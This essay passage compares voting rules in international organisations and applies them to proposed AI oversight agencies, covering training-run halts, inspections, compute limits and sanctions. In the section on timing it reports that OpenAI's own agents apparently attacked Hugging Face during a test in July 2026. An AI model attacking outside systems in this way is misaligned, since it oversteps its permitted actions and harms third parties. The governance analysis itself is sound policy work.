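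Hardt's statement that every member of the four organisations has a veto describes their habits better than their rules. If it were strictly true, the voting rule could not explain why one was faster than another. But the AU's Peace and Security Council, which began work in 2004, may decide by two-thirds if consensus fails, and the OAS's Permanent Council can decide by a majority of its members. The EU needed unanimity to launch a mission, and the OSCE needed consensus. The two organisations whose rules allow a vote were the two fastest, as the critics of high thresholds would expect. However, four averages are weak evidence, and the gap between the OAS and the OSCE is about six days.

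Hardt's later book, *Time to React* (2014), makes the same argument at length. The reviewer in The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014) finds its conclusions more persuasive than its methods. Hardt did not allow for differences between missions, though governments presumably think harder about sending a battalion than about sending a few civilian advisers. She also assumed that faster is better, and the reviewer questions whether a force that arrives quickly but without enough rifles is any help.

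The best example in Hardt's book supports critics of consensus rules more than Hardt's own thesis. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission there. Serbia's ambassador had made friends with colleagues at a regular lunch for women ambassadors, and she persuaded her government to let the mission continue. Under majority rule, the mission's survival would not have depended on those friendships.

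### Delay in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign voting rules at random, which governments do not do. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg tested Buchanan and Tullock's prediction that people with a veto will hold out for more. They put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to divide £20. Each group voted on one member's proposal, and if it failed, the sum shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. For half the students, a proposal needed two of the three votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three.

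In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, in which groups of three students bargained over how to divide a sum of money, 87% of first-round proposals passed when two votes were enough and 70% passed under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people are harder to please than two, but the students also voted differently. When a proposal offered someone about 30% of the money, roughly what a player could expect from continuing, 64% refused it under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that this is because a student who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next proposal, whereas a student with a veto cannot be left out.

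A failed proposal cost a tenth of the money, so first-round failures cost about 3% of it on average under unanimity and 1.3% under majority rule. The losers under majority rule lost much more, as nearly four-fifths of the proposals in the last ten periods gave the third member nothing. Unanimity protected everyone and wasted little money, though in an agency the delay could let a violation continue for another year.

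In a follow-up study, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule, and that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in small and large groups alike. The added delay from unanimity was not greater in the larger groups, although they had expected it to be, as Buchanan and Tullock had conjectured.

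The first experiment is limited as evidence about agencies in two ways. In a group of three, two votes are both a simple majority and two-thirds, so the result is evidence against unanimity but not against a two-thirds rule. The students were also dividing money, so a proposer could win over a reluctant member by offering a few more pounds. A government accused of cheating may reject any offer that includes an inspection, so a determined opponent can probably hold out longer than the experiment suggests.

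Majority voting can also be too quick. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) reports an experiment in which the sum to be divided changed over time, so groups sometimes did better by waiting. In theory, groups that need unanimity always wait when waiting is worthwhile, because everyone will share in the gain. A majority may settle too early because each member fears being left out of the next one. The experiment supported both predictions. An agency board faces a similar choice when better evidence is on its way. Members who have the votes today may prefer a finding now to waiting two months for a laboratory report, because some of their supporters might have left the board by then.

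### Who holds the block

Some high thresholds let a single government block a decision, while others require a large group to do so. The IMF's 2010 quota reform shows the difference. A member's quota determines how much it pays in and, largely, how many votes it has. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas, shift more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and under-represented economies, and give China the third-largest quota. They hoped to complete the reform by October 2012.

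The reform also changed how members choose the executive board, which required amending the founding treaty. Three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, had to accept the amendment. The United States, with nearly 17% of the votes, could block it alone. The American government had helped to negotiate the reform, but Congress would not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote.

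Congress used the delay to press the IMF to abolish an exemption that had made the Greek loan possible, much as Buchanan and Tullock would have predicted. The IMF abolished it in the same month. Meanwhile, the old quotas stayed in force, which suited the countries they favoured. The United States kept its veto under the new quotas too, with about 16.5% of the votes.

The veto delayed a change in who governs the IMF, but it did not paralyse the IMF, which could still borrow from its members. By 2012 they had promised several hundred billion dollars. At the WTO, by contrast, one member's objection has stopped the Appellate Body from hearing any appeals. A veto does the most damage when it blocks a decision the agency cannot work without.

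### Taking a blocked text to a body that votes

Governments that fail to reach consensus in one place can sometimes vote in another. States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and in August 1996 India blocked the final text. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it three weeks later by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

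The manoeuvre overcame only one obstacle, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. India had objected strongly to that clause, which it saw as pressure to join a treaty it had refused. Thirty years later the treaty was still not in force because it lacked ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission nonetheless runs the treaty's monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

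The Arms Trade Treaty fared better. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at the March 2013 conference, its supporters brought it to a vote in the General Assembly five days later. It passed by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions. It took effect in December 2014 because it required ratification by any 50 states rather than by every state on a fixed list. Russia and India abstained and have stayed out. The United States signed, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

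Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, may be heading the same way. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed launching negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

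The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no promise that it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Diplomats told InfoCom that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced organisers to cancel some formal sessions. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, nevertheless called the agreement an important achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

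| Text | Who blocked it | General Assembly vote | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | India | 158–3–5 | Not in force |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea, Syria | 154–3–23 | In force, without the United States, Russia or India |
| Autonomous weapons | Mainly Russia | None on a treaty text | Talks extended to 2028 |

Observers and former military officials quoted by InfoCom want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. There would be enough support, since the General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities, including one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. It is less clear what a new treaty would achieve. Campaigners left the convention in the 1990s to negotiate a ban on landmines, and most countries joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. A ban on autonomous weapons without those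 three would leave out most of the armies that are furthest ahead in developing them.

Consensus therefore delays a treaty text much less than it seems to, provided that enough governments are willing to go on without the objectors. But going on without them is of little use for enforcement. An accused state owes access only to inspectors whose authority it has accepted, so a majority that falls short of the threshold for an inspection cannot take the request to another organisation. At the OPCW, sponsors could move from the Council to the Conference because the same treaty created both.

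### Delay that a lower threshold would not cure

Some of the worst failures to act had little to do with the voting rule. During the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted unanimously on 21 April 1994 to cut the UN force there to about 270 people. It reversed itself in May and authorised 5,500 troops, but governments took months to supply them. The members that could have helped did not want to, and a simple majority rule would not have changed that.

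The IAEA Board's 37-month delay in its first Iran case also came under a simple majority rule. Critics of high thresholds can fairly answer that such cases show only that a low threshold does not guarantee prompt action. But if agencies can be slow for other reasons, critics cannot blame a high threshold just because an agency that has one is slow. They need a case in which most members wanted to act and the rule stopped them, such as the IMF's reform or the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

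### Outvoted governments that do not comply

A low threshold may produce decisions that nobody carries out. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, 2006) examines this problem. International agencies usually have no courts or police to enforce their decisions, so an outvoted government complies only if future membership is worth more to it than what it would gain by ignoring the decision now. Most models of voting assume that everyone obeys the result, as citizens mostly do when the law is enforced.

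In a simple version, a government obeys an unwelcome decision if its loss *c* from doing so is less than the value of its future benefits from the agency, *b* × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Here *b* is its average yearly benefit, and *δ* is the value it puts on each year's benefit relative to the year before. Suppose obeying means a loss of 10 and membership brings 1 a year. If *δ* is 0.95, the future benefits are worth 19 and the government obeys. If *δ* is 0.85, perhaps because an election is near or the agency looks unstable, they are worth only 5.7 and it disobeys.

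Maggi and Morelli conclude that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, since it never requires a government to do something it has voted against. In their model, if the most efficient majority rule cannot get members to comply, a stricter one short of unanimity, such as two-thirds, cannot either. An outvoted government saves as much by defecting whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 80 to 20.

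The EU's relocation quotas fit the theory well, since Hungary was outvoted and accepted no asylum seekers, even though a court could rule against it. But the theory concerns joint measures that every member must carry out itself. An agency can publish a finding, suspend a member's vote or refer a case to the Security Council without the accused state's help. An outvoted government's disobedience matters less for those decisions, so the case for a lower threshold is stronger.

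### The veto in the Baruch Plan

Governments may also refuse to join an agency whose decisions they cannot block. The best-known example is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In June 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities worldwide and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that the Security Council be able to punish violators by majority vote, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

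Baruch reasoned that a state with a veto could break the agreement and then block its own punishment. The Soviet Union expected to be in the minority in the new authority as well as in the Council. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first, and he defended the veto. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not produce an agency, because controlling atomic energy without the Soviet Union would have been pointless. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

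The veto was probably not the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb, and the plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the United States kept its own bombs until the controls were working. Moscow had also made a concession on voting. In December 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, which left punishing violations as the main dispute about voting.

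Dean Acheson, whose committee had drafted the plan Baruch built on, thought it was a mistake for Baruch to demand an end to the veto on punishing violators. He believed the demand would make Soviet agreement much less likely and gain nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. The IAEA's founders later separated reporting violations from punishing them. The Soviet Union joined in 1957 even though the Board of Governors could outvote it and report a violation, because only the Security Council could order sanctions, and the Soviet Union kept its veto there.

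## Voting rules for an AI agency, decision by decision

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether a majority should be able to punish a great power. Anyone designing an AI agency has to settle the same question for the United States and China. Researchers have published designs in which the two countries can lose a vote, designs in which each has a veto, and designs in which the United States has a majority by itself.

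### One vote each on a council of fifteen

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The treaty would ban training runs (the calculations that produce AI models) of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require members to report those above 10^22 to the agency in advance.

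ISIA's Executive Council has 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten seats rotate by region. Under Article III, the Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. It needs two-thirds to appoint or recall the director-general, or to exempt an activity such as medical AI from the limit. A majority decides everything else, including inspections, raising the limit for everyone, a finding that a member has broken the treaty, and a recommendation that members take "protective actions", which can mean air strikes on a data centre.

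No member has a veto, so the others could order an inspection in the United States or China over both countries' objections. How the majority is counted is less clear. Article III counts members "present and voting", while the article on inspections requires a majority of the Council. If only ten members attend and all of them vote, six votes are enough if the rule means a majority of those voting, but eight are needed if it means a majority of the whole Council. The quorum is ten, so six members can also block any decision by staying away, even if the other nine agree.

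### A veto each for the United States and China

According to the commentary on the treaty, governments may not trust an international body with this much power, and the United States and China could start without other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) develop that option in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and much of their text matches the ISIA treaty.

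The proposed Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It can act only if both agree, and either can veto a decision by the technical staff. The Council may admit other states, but each would get a veto too.

The effect of these vetoes depends on what happens without approval. A surprise inspection needs the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, so either can refuse one on its own territory. A training run above 10^22 operations may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so either government can stop the other's run by withholding a signature. Under the ISIA treaty, by contrast, a run below the 10^24 limit may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, though the agency can keep extending that period.

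The agreement is weakest against hidden sites, where no inspector is present. For such sites, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on each country's own intelligence services.

The two Council members can amend the agreement for everyone, and other states have no vote. A state that objects can leave only after a year's notice, and by then it must have given up its large clusters of AI chips or made them unusable.

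### Votes in proportion to investment

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill proposes an organisation that would itself try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

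The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States has 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. The project reserves 10% for countries that follow its rules and sells the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, which get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone or block them. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Four founders can therefore block a major decision even if they own very little.

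The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires two-thirds of the votes but leaves out the condition on founders. If the threshold applies to all the equity, the United States and the other eight founders together hold 67%, barely enough. But company shares carry no votes, and unsold shares presumably don't either. If only voting shares count, and no other country has yet bought any, the United States has 52 of at most 77 points, or at least 67.5%. It could then make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty.

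*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF, advises negotiators to consider the threshold as well as the voting weights. In MacAskill's proposal, for example, 52% of the equity can mean a veto or complete control, depending on the threshold and what it counts.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's interim rules of 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 points, which required some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could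 delay such a decision but not permanently block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

### What each design requires

| Decision | ISIA treaty | US–China agreement | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Agency orders it | Staff order it, either government can veto | United States alone |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority | Both governments | No rule given |
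| Lower the compute limit | Director-general for 30 days, then majority | Director-general for 30 days, then both governments | United States alone |
| Raise the compute limit | Majority | Either government can veto | United States alone |
| Sanction a member | Majority | Both governments | Two-thirds |
| Dismiss the head | Two-thirds | Both governments | No rule given |
| Amend the treaty | No member state objects | Both governments | Two-thirds |

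Some of these entries depend on interpretation. The ISIA treaty, for instance, does not say which part of the agency orders a halt.

The United States and China would probably reject the ISIA rules as they stand. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why in a discussion of AI chips that enforce agreed rules automatically. If *k* of *n* votes are enough to update the rules, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block an update alone. With ten of fifteen votes required, that is six. If a major state had fewer, the others might slow down the chips or models that it mainly uses, over a political quarrel or to make it share its technology. It would therefore want something close to a veto. But the paper adds that a supermajority's power over a single state could be welcome as a check on concentrated power.

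### The time available for a vote

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The IAEA Board normally needs 72 hours' notice for an extra meeting. If a similar AI board had received a request in the first hour of the attack, it would have met on 14 July, after the attack had ended and six days before it could learn which company was probably responsible. No voting threshold could have stopped the attack. A quick decision might have been useful from 20 July if OpenAI had been unwilling to act itself.

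A secret training run could also finish before a vote. The ISIA commentary estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for 10^22 operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would reach the 10^24 limit in about 17 hours, although real runs are slower because chips rarely work at full speed. ISIA's Council may spend 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes on an inspection, and the inspected state then has another 24 hours to open the site.

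Drafters could let the agency decide urgent matters first and have the council vote afterwards. The next table lists a suggested rule for each decision, assuming a council of fifteen in which an abstention counts against a proposal.

| Decision | First step | Votes needed | If the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run or a running model | Head of the agency orders it for 30 days | 8 of 15 to extend it | The halt ends |
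| Inspect a site | Head of the agency or any member requests it | 10 of 15 to stop it within 24 hours | The inspectors go |
| Lower a compute limit | Head of the agency orders it for 30 days | 8 of 15 to keep it | The old limit returns |
| Raise a limit or grant an exemption | Head of the agency proposes it | 10 of 15 | The limit stays until it expires |
| Sanction a member | Independent panel reports on the facts | 10 of the 14 other members | No sanction, but halts and inspections can continue |
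| Dismiss the head | Independent panel hears the case | 10 of 15 | The head stays |
| Widen the mandate | Members negotiate an amendment | Two-thirds of all member states | The old mandate stays |

### Halting a training run

A mistaken halt leaves expensive chips idle and delays the developer, which can usually save its progress and continue later. If the agency fails to halt a dangerous training run, the finished model may spread, since anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can use it elsewhere. The harm from waiting is greater and harder to undo, so one official should be able to order a halt without a vote.

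Both MIRI-linked drafts broadly allow this, but only for training runs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an order to stop training would not have covered them. The power should also cover models that are already running.

An official could abuse the power to halt training runs, such as by repeatedly stopping one country's developers while their rivals carry on. A 30-day limit reduces the damage, especially if the same evidence cannot justify a second halt. The ISIA treaty has no such limit on pauses. The agency can pause a run, or a whole "class of training runs", until it considers them safe. By contrast, an emergency cut in the compute limit lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A director-general who lost that vote could apparently get the same result by pausing every run above the size he wanted to ban.

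MacAskill would also give the leaders of all nine founding members access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, one member could halt the work, while decrypting the model weights would take six. This would strongly protect the project against a takeover by the United States, but it would also let one government block the others over an unrelated dispute.

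### Approving an inspection

An inspection should go ahead unless ten members vote to stop it. An unnecessary inspection takes up the developer's time and may permanently expose its secrets, but inspectors can reduce the risk of exposure by examining code on the developer's premises and taking no copies. The MIRI agreement forbids inspectors to remove data from a training facility. If a necessary inspection doesn't happen, a forbidden training run may continue until it finishes, and no comparable safeguard reduces that risk.

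On the fifteen-member board from the earlier calculations, this reversed threshold would almost never block a justified request, but it would let through more than a quarter of unjustified ones. The ISIA treaty caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, which is a useful safeguard against harassment.

Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of people approved in advance, but a government could in effect veto inspections by repeatedly rejecting names. Drafters could prevent this by giving each state a limited time, say a month, to object to anyone on the list, after which the agency could choose freely from it.

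Requesting an inspection is still the difficult part, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's unused challenge inspections show. If an AI agency's own analysts could start the procedure, no government would have to accuse another in public. The ISIA treaty partly allows this, because its Council can propose an inspection based on the staff's analysis. The treaty also requires members to move all large chip clusters into declared facilities under regular monitoring, so there would be fewer votes, mainly on suspected sites outside that system.

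### Lowering a limit and raising it again

Lowering a compute limit should probably require a smaller majority than raising it. The more dangerous mistake is a limit that is too loose, which can result from wrongly rejecting a cut or wrongly approving an increase. If a limit that is too loose does ten times as much harm as one that is too tight, the best threshold for the fifteen members in the earlier calculations is eight votes to lower the limit and ten to raise it.

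The result depends heavily on the ratio. If a limit that is too loose is a thousand times as harmful as one that is too strict, the best thresholds are six votes to lower the limit and twelve to raise it, so a minority could tighten the rules for everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept that conclusion, but a government that thinks the danger exaggerated would not, even if it agreed with the voting mathematics.

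The published drafts do not follow this logic consistently. Under the ISIA treaty, the Council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt a single project from the limit, but only a majority to raise the limit for everyone. If the director-general proposed it, eight members who lacked the ten votes for an exemption could raise the limit for everyone, which would do more harm. The commentary presents the treaty's strict amendment procedure as a protection against pressure to relax the limits, but the Council can relax them without an amendment.

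Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes using evidence instead of votes to make the limit harder to raise than to lower. His agency could lower it to compensate for better algorithms, but could raise it only if that were safe, with something like "provable safety guarantees". Someone would still have to decide whether the evidence met that standard, so the voting rule would matter again unless the treaty left the judgement to an independent panel.

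When lowering a limit takes fewer votes than raising it, restrictions become hard to undo. Once eight members have lowered a limit, six can keep it in place even if the other nine think it has become pointless. Some of the six might have selfish reasons. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. A country that has such models could vote to keep the limit because it stops others from catching up. Members who foresee this may refuse to lower the limit in the first place, which would defeat the purpose of the lower threshold. The OPCW's suspension of Syria, which is easier to keep than to lift, shows that the worry is realistic.

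Technical progress weakens the objection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10^24 operations would allow models as capable as those that had previously needed 9 × 10^24. Members who wanted the same protection would have to keep lowering the limit, and each failed vote would loosen it in practice. But MIRI's agreement also bans the research behind this progress. If the ban worked, the limit would no longer loosen on its own, and the danger of entrenchment would return.

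An expiry date is the better remedy. A limit could last three years, for example, and then need eight votes to renew. Ten votes could still raise it before then. The renewal might not get eight votes for reasons unrelated to safety, so the vote should take place well before the limit expires.

### Sanctioning a member

Sanctions do serious harm if the accused state is innocent, and lifting them later does not undo it. Sanctions can usually wait if the agency has already halted the dangerous activity and sent inspectors. A high threshold therefore makes more sense for sanctions than for any other decision, and the accused member should have no vote.

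ISIA's rule is too lenient. If ten members attended and all voted, six might be enough to find a violation and recommend an attack on a data centre. The IAEA Board's finding against Iran authorised no force but still gave Israel and the United States some cover for their attacks, and an explicit recommendation would give an attacker much more.

But requiring more votes would not prevent such an attack. Both drafts let any member take protective actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the Council reviews those actions only afterwards. The US–China rule makes this worse because each government could block any finding against itself. China could veto a finding that it had cheated, and the United States could then attack and veto a finding that its attack was unjustified. A veto on sanctions would be safer if the treaty did not also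 authorise members to use force on their own.

The United States and China might accept a compromise modeled on the IAEA. A majority of the AI council would decide whether a violation had taken place, and a separate body where both countries had a veto would decide the punishment. Either country could then block sanctions against itself, but the agency could still publish the finding, which would give other governments grounds to restrict trade in chips or refuse that country's AI products.

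### Dismissing the head

The director-general of an AI agency would have more power than José Bustani had at the OPCW, because they could stop companies' work and change limits overnight. This would give powerful governments more reason to remove an independent director-general, and it would also give ordinary members more reason to fear a bad one.

The ISIA treaty's two-thirds threshold is reasonable if it means ten of the fifteen members. If it means two-thirds of those voting, seven votes could be enough at a meeting of ten. An independent panel should also hold a hearing before any dismissal. Bustani never had such a hearing.

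Under a two-thirds rule, six members could protect an incompetent or biased director-general from removal. Drafters can limit the damage by letting eight members suspend the director-general's emergency powers to order halts and change limits while the panel hears the case. A deputy would exercise those powers during the suspension. A hostile majority could use this to weaken the director-general, but it could not choose the replacement.

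Appointments also need a default. Under the US–China agreement, either government could leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate, much as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body. If the deputy took over automatically, a vacancy would no longer stop emergency orders.

### Widening the mandate

Adding tasks to the agency's mandate is seldom urgent, and tasks are hard to take away once the agency has staff and a budget for them. The case for a high threshold is therefore strong, and the old mandate should stand if the vote falls short. The ISIA treaty goes further and lets any single member state block an amendment. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so it can pass without any action from governments that are indifferent to it.

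Such a strict rule may lead to change in less visible ways. Both drafts allow the agency to redefine "restricted research" without an amendment. In ISIA, a majority of the Council can approve the new definition, and the commentary mentions research into consumer hardware as an area the agency might later want to restrict. An agency that began with a few large laboratories could therefore extend its restrictions to ordinary computing with eight votes, although a formal amendment would need every member's consent.

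Requiring the approval of two-thirds of all member states would be safer if the rule also covered any definition that brought a new kind of activity under the agency's control. The United States and China would probably want a veto here too. If each could veto new tasks but not halts and inspections, the agency could still do its original job during a dispute between them.

MacAskill suggests an interim treaty that members must replace within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreement in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. But a government that already controlled AGI would have much less reason to give up votes than the United States had in Intelsat.

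### Measures that lapse without a supermajority

Emergency measures would be safer for the accused if they lapsed after 30 days unless two-thirds of the members renewed them. The official could act at once, but supporters of the measure would then have to find the votes to continue it. On the fifteen-member board, requiring ten votes would almost always end an unjustified measure at the first renewal, though requiring a simple majority would usually do so too.

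The protection has a serious drawback if the measure has to last. A single vote would seldom end a justified measure, but one that members must renew every 30 days needs eleven renewals to last 360 days. If members judged the evidence afresh each time, the measure would survive all eleven only 50% of the time under a two-thirds rule, compared with 95% under a simple majority. This exaggerates the loss, because real members would mostly repeat their earlier votes, but a measure could still fail after elections or changes of membership.

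A bloc of five members that always sided with the developer's home country could do more harm. Under a two-thirds rule, a justified measure would probably lapse at its first renewal, so the developer could just wait 30 days. Under the US–China agreement, a developer could wait out an emergency limit whenever its own government was on the Council, because the limit lapses unless both governments approve it.

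Longer renewals solve part of the problem. With two six-month renewals, a justified measure would last a little over a year 88% of the time under a two-thirds rule. The threshold could also rise with the length of the measure. Eight votes could extend a halt to six months, and a longer halt would need ten. Intelsat did the reverse, lowering its requirement after 60 days so that a minority could not block a launch indefinitely. A rising threshold suits a halt because the evidence should improve with time. On the first day the director-general may have only a suspicion, but after six months inspectors should know what the model can do, and sponsors who still cannot convince ten members probably have a weak case.
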